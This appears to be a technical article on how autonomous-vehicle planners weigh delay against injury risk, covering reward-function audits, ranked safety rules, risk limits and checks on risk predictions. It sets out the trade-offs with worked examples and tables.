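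The model's choices depended on the routes as well as on its instructions. When the steadier route was certain to make them late, only 17% of the simulated retired workers chose it, because the riskier one gave them a chance of being on time. Responding in this way makes simulated travellers useful for traffic simulations, where the modeller can match the mix of travellers to a real population.

Neither study included questions about injuries. A language model could answer such questions, but its training data may include government documents that give the official value of a statistical life, so its answer could just repeat the number the survey was supposed to check. A designer also can't learn from a model how much risk the residents of a particular street would accept.

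Simulated respondents are more useful for testing a survey before people take it. Researchers can instruct them to value a minor injury at 1,000 hours, run the whole questionnaire, and see whether the analysis recovers that figure. If the result is 3,000, the questions or the statistics may be at fault, or the model may not have followed its instructions. A simple program that chooses according to the logit formula can help identify the cause, because researchers know its preferences exactly.

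## Putting the weights into a planner and checking what they imply

A planner has to score every outcome in the same unit, and seconds of delay are a convenient choice. If one second of delay has a weight of 1, a minor injury valued at 2,130 hours of delay has a weight of 2,130 × 3,600, or about 7.7 million. A one-in-a-million chance of a minor injury therefore adds about 7.7 to the score.

Planners usually predict collisions first and then how badly each one would injure someone. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist now, which adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, or wait 20 seconds for a wider gap. The shares in the second column are invented, and the costs use the official severity fractions.

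| Injury to the cyclist | Share of collisions | Cost in seconds | Share × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 70% | 7.7 million | 5.4 million |
| Moderate | 20% | 120 million | 24 million |
| Serious | 10% | 268 million | 27 million |

The average weight of a collision is about 56 million, so the risk is equivalent to 56 seconds and the car waits. If the engineers had treated every collision as a minor injury, the risk would have been equivalent to 7.7 seconds and the car would have passed. Minor injuries make up 70% of the outcomes but contribute less than a tenth of the average weight, so the predicted share of worse injuries matters more here than the exact weight on a minor one.

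To predict severity, Geisslinger and colleagues start with how much the impact changes each party's speed:

change in A's speed = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × speed of A relative to B

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. S-shaped curves fitted to US crash records, one for people inside vehicles and one for people outside them, convert these changes into probabilities of serious or worse injury. A planner that also counts minor and moderate injuries would need curves for those too.

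The point of impact also matters. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and gives every pair of circles its own severity, so a blow to the side can count for more than one to the rear. The circles extend slightly beyond the real vehicles, so the method overestimates the chance of a collision. Overestimating is the safer error, but it has the same effect as a higher weight. If the estimate is twice the true probability, the car behaves as if a minor injury were worth 4,260 hours.

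Engineers also have to avoid counting one collision many times, because a planner checks for overlaps at many moments along a path. If the chance of hitting the cyclist is one in a million at each of 20 moments, adding the chances gives 20 in a million, though most of that is probably the same collision. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest single value, which here is one in a million. The true figure is between the two, and that twentyfold gap is much wider than the roughly fourfold range in the official exchange rate.

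### Reward functions that scored a crash above staying parked

For years, researchers who trained driving software chose their weights without any valuation. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and were able to calculate scores for nine reward functions. They compared a car that stays parked, one that reaches its destination, and one that drives well until it crashes halfway.

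Seven of the nine designs gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. This can happen when a car earns more for driving than it loses by crashing. In one design from 2019, a car could earn almost 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 points for a collision. Driving well for 25 seconds and then crashing would score about 1,200, while a parked car would score less than zero.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the share of successful trips, p, at which driving and staying parked score equally:

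score when parked = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash

In their worked example, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), so p = 0.25. Driving therefore has the higher expected score as long as there is more than one successful trip for every three crashes. If trips are 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 0.83 km.

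None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (The estimate for drunk teenagers multiplies the crash rate of US drivers of that age by 37. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

Human crash rates are only a rough benchmark, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. Most people would keep driving if their risk rose a little, so their current risk is below the indifference point, where a trip is barely worth making. A valuation gives a more direct benchmark. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $10 more to the passenger than staying at home, and an injury crash costs $329,500, the federal figure. The trip is worth making if fewer than about one in 33,000 such trips ends in an injury crash, or one crash per 330,000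 km. A good planner should normally drive far more safely than that, because much of the remaining risk is easy to avoid.

Researchers set crash penalties low because a car that is still learning crashes often, and a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with software that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues instead propose expressing all the rewards and penalties in money, using official figures such as the value of a statistical life.

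### The same test on newer rewards

The audit covers research published up to 2020, not the robotaxis now in service, but the test works just as well on newer designs. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated cars 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. Cars can continue after a crash, so one that crashes and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, compared with 0 for a car that never moves.

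*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also gives 1 point for reaching the goal. Its collision penalty is a random amount between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The table omits the smaller terms in both designs and, unless stated otherwise, is based on the assumption that a crash ends the trip.

| Reward | Parked | Success | Crash | Crashes per 100 trips at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
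| *Building reliable sim driving agents*, car still arrives | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | any number |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents*, car never arrives | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 57 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, lowest penalty at 10 m/s | 0 | 1 | −1 | 50 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, highest penalty at 10 m/s | 0 | 1 | −4 | 20 |
| $10 trip, official cost of an injury crash | 0 | 10 | −329,500 | 0.003 |

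These cars may still have few crashes, since they score more by arriving safely. The low penalties matter when driving safely takes longer. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* deducts 0.000025 points for each second of driving, so a collision at 10 m/s loses as many points as 11 to 44 hours of driving. It deducts nothing while the car stands still, such as when it waits at a junction.

Some of this is deliberate. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each car's collision penalty at random to fill a simulation with varied drivers. A car at 10 m/s loses between 0 and 2 points in a collision and gains 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. Random penalties make sense for simulated traffic, as long as nobody uses these weights in a real vehicle.

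Other designs rely on a collision penalty that simply looks large. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests "a large negative number, like -3000". *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has separate rewards for fast and comfortable driving, and makes the collision penalty large enough to dominate the other goals. Whether a penalty is large depends on the other rewards available to the car. If every tenth of a second of safe driving earned 1 point, a 3,000-point penalty would cancel out five minutes of safe driving.

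A single collision penalty also treats minor and severe collisions alike. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) replaces the whole score for a 3.2-second stretch of driving with −5 if the car hits anything, whether it scrapes a post or runs into a pedestrian. It also multiplies later rewards by 0.99 for every tenth of a second, a common practice called discounting. If a designer applied the same discounting to a penalty of 1 per second of delay, an injury a minute away would count about 1/400 as much as an immediate one, and waiting forever would add a total penalty of only 10, equal to 10 seconds of undiscounted delay. The car would then never enter a junction where every gap in traffic carried an immediate two-in-a-million chance of a minor injury.

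Extra terms can also distort the exchange rate. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for being only a few seconds from a collision among the rewards researchers use. If a planner already penalizes the probability of injury, adding such a penalty counts the same danger twice. The review also lists a small bonus for each moment without a collision, which a car would receive even while parked.

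A sound reward doesn't guarantee a safe car. In one simulation in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a fuller version of the reward lowered the collision rate from 42.5% to 35.5%. The complete version did better, but the agents were still far from safe enough for a road.

### How precise a weight has to be

The choice of speed shows how much an error in the weight matters. Suppose the time cost of a kilometre is proportional to 1/v, where v is the speed, and the risk of injury is proportional to v⁴:

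cost per kilometre = T ÷ v + W × k × v⁴

T is the cost of an hour, W the weight on an injury and k a measure of how dangerous the road is. The cost is lowest when:

v = (T ÷ 4Wk)^(1/5)

The best speed therefore varies with the fifth root of the exchange rate, so tripling the weight on injury lowers the best speed by only about 20%. In the next table, the best speed with the right weight is 50 km/h. If that weight is 2,130 hours per minor injury, 50 km/h would be the best speed on a street where a car travelling at that speed injures someone every 426,000 km.

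| Weight used ÷ right weight | Speed | Injuries per km, relative to the best speed | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 79 km/h | 6.3 | 77% |
| 1/3 | 62 km/h | 2.4 | 12% |
| 1/2 | 57 km/h | 1.7 | 4% |
| 1 | 50 km/h | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 44 km/h | 0.57 | 3% |
| 3 | 40 km/h | 0.42 | 8% |
| 10 | 32 km/h | 0.16 | 30% |

Getting the valuation wrong by a factor of two raises the total loss from delay and injury by less than 5%, so a designer setting speeds doesn't need a very precise valuation. The official range of 990 to 4,220 hours corresponds to speeds from 58 down to 44 km/h. Errors of a factor of ten matter much more, and setting the weight too low is worse than setting it too high by the same factor.

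The total cost also doesn't show who is harmed by a wrong weight. Using half the right weight raises the total by only 4%, because the time saved makes up for most of the harm, but it causes 74% more injuries. If most of those injuries happen to pedestrians, the small rise in the total understates how much worse off they are.

These results depend on how steeply risk rises with speed. The risk of minor injuries may rise more slowly than the fourth power of speed. If risk rose with the square of speed, tripling the weight would lower the best speed by 31%.

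Two routes are almost equally good near the weight at which the car switches between them, even though route choices look more sensitive because a small change in the weight can switch the car from one to the other. In the two-route example, taking the faster route by mistake is as bad as a delay of 1.3 minutes at the official 1,885 hours, and about 15 minutes at 4,220 hours.

### Ranked rules instead of weights

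Designers who distrust weights can strictly rank their goals instead. The planner then compares options on the most important goal first and uses the next goal only to break ties. This is called lexicographic choice, and drivers who always take the route with the fewest deaths choose the same way. If safety ranks first, no amount of saved time justifies any added risk.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* softens this by giving each rule a limit. Options that stay within the limit count as equally good on that rule, and lower-ranked rules determine which is preferred. In its example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Harm from a collision is measured as the square of the impact speed.

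| Action | Chance of hitting someone | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0% | – | 0 |
| Keep going but move over 1 metre | 0% | – | 0 |

Slowing gently has almost eight times the expected harm of keeping going, because a pedestrian may think the car is giving way and step out. A planner that models pedestrians as unaffected by the car's speed would leave out this risk, whatever its weights.

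The choice depends on the limits. If the car may accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, it keeps going. With a stricter limit, it brakes hard, or moves over if the designer allows it to leave its lane slightly. The probabilities are illustrative, but 0.1% would be an extremely lenient limit for one manoeuvre. A car that took that risk a hundred times a day would hit someone about every ten days. If a serious injury is valued at 268 million seconds of delay, a weighted planner would accept about 75 hours of delay to avoid a 0.1% chance of one.

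Rankings match many human judgments. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sorted driving rules into ranked groups, with avoiding collisions at the top. Its ranking agreed with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories 80.9% of the time. The typical individual agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. But the researchers left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data, so the result doesn't test how people trade safety against delay.

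The best ranking also changed with the situation. When several pedestrians walked up close to the car, people mostly wanted it to hold its course, while the standard ranking favoured swerving to leave more room. Fitting a separate ranking to each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, though the researchers measured this on the same data they used for the fitting.

Chang and colleagues bring weights back when they score a car's rule violations. The penalty for breaking a rule is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the penalty is 8 for breaking the top rule, which forbids collisions, and 4, 1 and 1 for the others, so one collision outweighs all the other violations combined. This works because each rule counts only once, however badly the car breaks it.

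*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a way to enforce such a priority, using software that checks whether a car can make up for a lost safety reward. This rules out accepting a crash in exchange for progress, but it also rules out small, sensible trades if the designer counts coming slightly too close to a kerb as "unsafe".

### Risk limits and their hidden exchange rate

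A risk limit seems to avoid valuations altogether. The designer sets a maximum chance of injury, and the car minimises delay within it. Mathematically, though, a limit that affects the car's behaviour has an exchange rate of its own. The standard way to solve such a problem is to minimise:

delay + λ × (risk − limit)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. At the best solution, it equals the delay the car would save per unit of extra risk if the designer loosened the risk limit slightly. If delay is measured in hours and risk in expected minor injuries, λ is in hours per minor injury.

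In the speed example, suppose the limit is one minor injury per 426,000 km. On the original street, the car drives at 50 km/h and λ is 2,130 hours. The table adds two streets, one a third as dangerous as the original at any given speed and the other three times as dangerous.

| Danger of the street | Speed at the limit | Implied hours per minor injury |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 66 km/h | 1,620 |
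| Original | 50 km/h | 2,130 |
| Three times | 38 km/h | 2,800 |

The same limit implies three different exchange rates. An economist would object that this wastes time or safety, because the cars could prevent more injuries for the same total delay by driving a little slower on the safest street and a little faster on the most dangerous one. Where heavy traffic already keeps risk below the limit, λ is zero, so the planner gives no weight to reducing risk further, even when that would be easy.

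Reinforcement learning can find the multiplier λ automatically. λ grows while the system exceeds its risk budget, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses this method with a limit on collision probability times harm for all road users. It also replays dangerous moments more often during training because they are rare in ordinary driving data. A designer can then divide the final λ by the penalty for a second of delay and compare the result with people's valuations.

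There is still a good case for limits. The economist's plan would expose people on the most dangerous street to extra risk, and a limit protects them even when many passengers are in a hurry. A limit also stops the planner from choosing a very dangerous manoeuvre because of an error in the value of time.

Limits are easier to debate in public, too. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that a stated maximum risk makes a car's behaviour more transparent and lets society discuss how much risk to accept in return for mobility. They leave both the limit and the weights open, and in their simulations they weighted every ethical principle equally. Combining weights with a limit, as they do, has the main advantages of each, but the designer must justify both.

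The unit of a risk cap also matters. A cap of one in a million per manoeuvre allows ten times as much risk on a trip with ten manoeuvres as on a trip with one. If the software counts changing lanes and turning as two manoeuvres instead of one, the car can take twice the risk without exceeding the cap. A cap per kilometre or per hour avoids this, but it could let the car impose all the permitted risk on one pedestrian.

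### Injuries caused by caution

The maneuvers a planner makes to avoid danger can injure people. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries, including sprains and whiplash, to people testing Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Zoox test drivers said their vehicles also braked hard for things that weren't there.

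Richman gives no distance driven, so these cases don't show how often braking injures someone, and test drivers spend far more time in the cars than passengers do. But a planner that counts only the delay from braking will brake hard too readily. Suppose an emergency stop delays the trip by 5 seconds and gives the person inside a 1 in 2,000 chance of a minor injury (an invented figure). The table shows how likely a serious injury to a pedestrian must be for stopping to be worthwhile, assuming that stopping would prevent it.

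| What the planner counts | Cost of stopping | Brake if the chance of a serious injury exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 5 seconds | 1 in 54 million |
| Delay and injury from braking | 3,839 seconds | 1 in 70,000 |

Both planners stop for a child in the road, but only the first makes an emergency stop for a plastic bag that has a one-in-a-million chance of being something that matters. A penalty for discomfort doesn't fix this unless it is large enough to account for injuries from the stop, and a vehicle following close behind adds to the risk. Braking earlier and more gently is often best, which requires better detection rather than a different weight.

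### When the predicted risk is wrong

Prediction errors include missed dangers as well as false alarms. Predicting a risk ten times too low has the same effect as setting its weight ten times too low. In the speed example, it would raise the speed from 50 to 79 km/h and cause more than six times as many injuries, however carefully researchers had surveyed the public.

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) found the problem in simulated left turns at a junction. With a strict risk limit, the car took longer because it waited until it was more certain of a safe gap. With looser limits, it sometimes failed because it had misjudged what other drivers intended. A tighter limit can therefore compensate for poor predictions, but it adds delay. Designers should recognise that this extra caution doesn't reflect how people value injuries.

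Many risk models leave out some causes of error. Geisslinger and colleagues include uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not the chance that the car has failed to detect someone. Li and Okhrin predict vehicles' paths with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists they use the recorded paths with random noise added. A real car doesn't know where a pedestrian is about to walk, so its estimates are likely to be least accurate for pedestrians and cyclists, who are also the easiest to hurt.

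Errors in risk estimates don't cancel out, even if they are too high as often as too low, because the planner picks the option that looks best. Suppose ten possible paths all have a true risk of two in a million, and the software independently estimates each at either one or four in a million with equal probability. The chance that at least one estimate is too low is 99.9%. If the delays are equal, the planner will choose a path with a low estimate, and the true risk will be twice that estimate. Engineers should therefore check predictions for the manoeuvres the car chose, not for all the ones it considered.

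Engineers can't check a single prediction of a one-in-a-million risk, but they can add up many predictions and compare the total with what happens. If a fleet's predicted risks over a year sum to 10 collisions and 40 happen, the predictions were on average about four times too low, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Engineers can run this check sooner for minor collisions than for deaths, because minor collisions are more common. Predictions that are right on average can still be far off in one kind of situation, such as encounters with pedestrians at night, so engineers need separate totals wherever they have enough data.

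Designers can also test whether a reward function agrees with people. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), compares a person's ranking of outcomes with the reward function's and scores the match from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The outcomes can be uncertain, such as a trip with a small chance of a crash. As with the alignment score for learned weights, a reward function can score high with a badly wrong exchange rate unless the comparisons include close choices between delay and injury.

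The most complete check is to measure in simulation how the finished car trades time against the risk of injury. An engineer sets up a manoeuvre with a known one-in-a-million chance of a minor injury, then lengthens the wait for a safer alternative until the car chooses the manoeuvre instead. If the planner weights a minor injury at 2,130 hours, the car should switch when the wait reaches about 7.7 seconds. If it switches at 25 seconds, its effective weight is almost 7,000 hours, perhaps because the software overestimates the chance of a collision or counts the same danger twice. Repeating the test with cyclists, pedestrians and passengers at risk would show whether the car applies the same weight to each of them.
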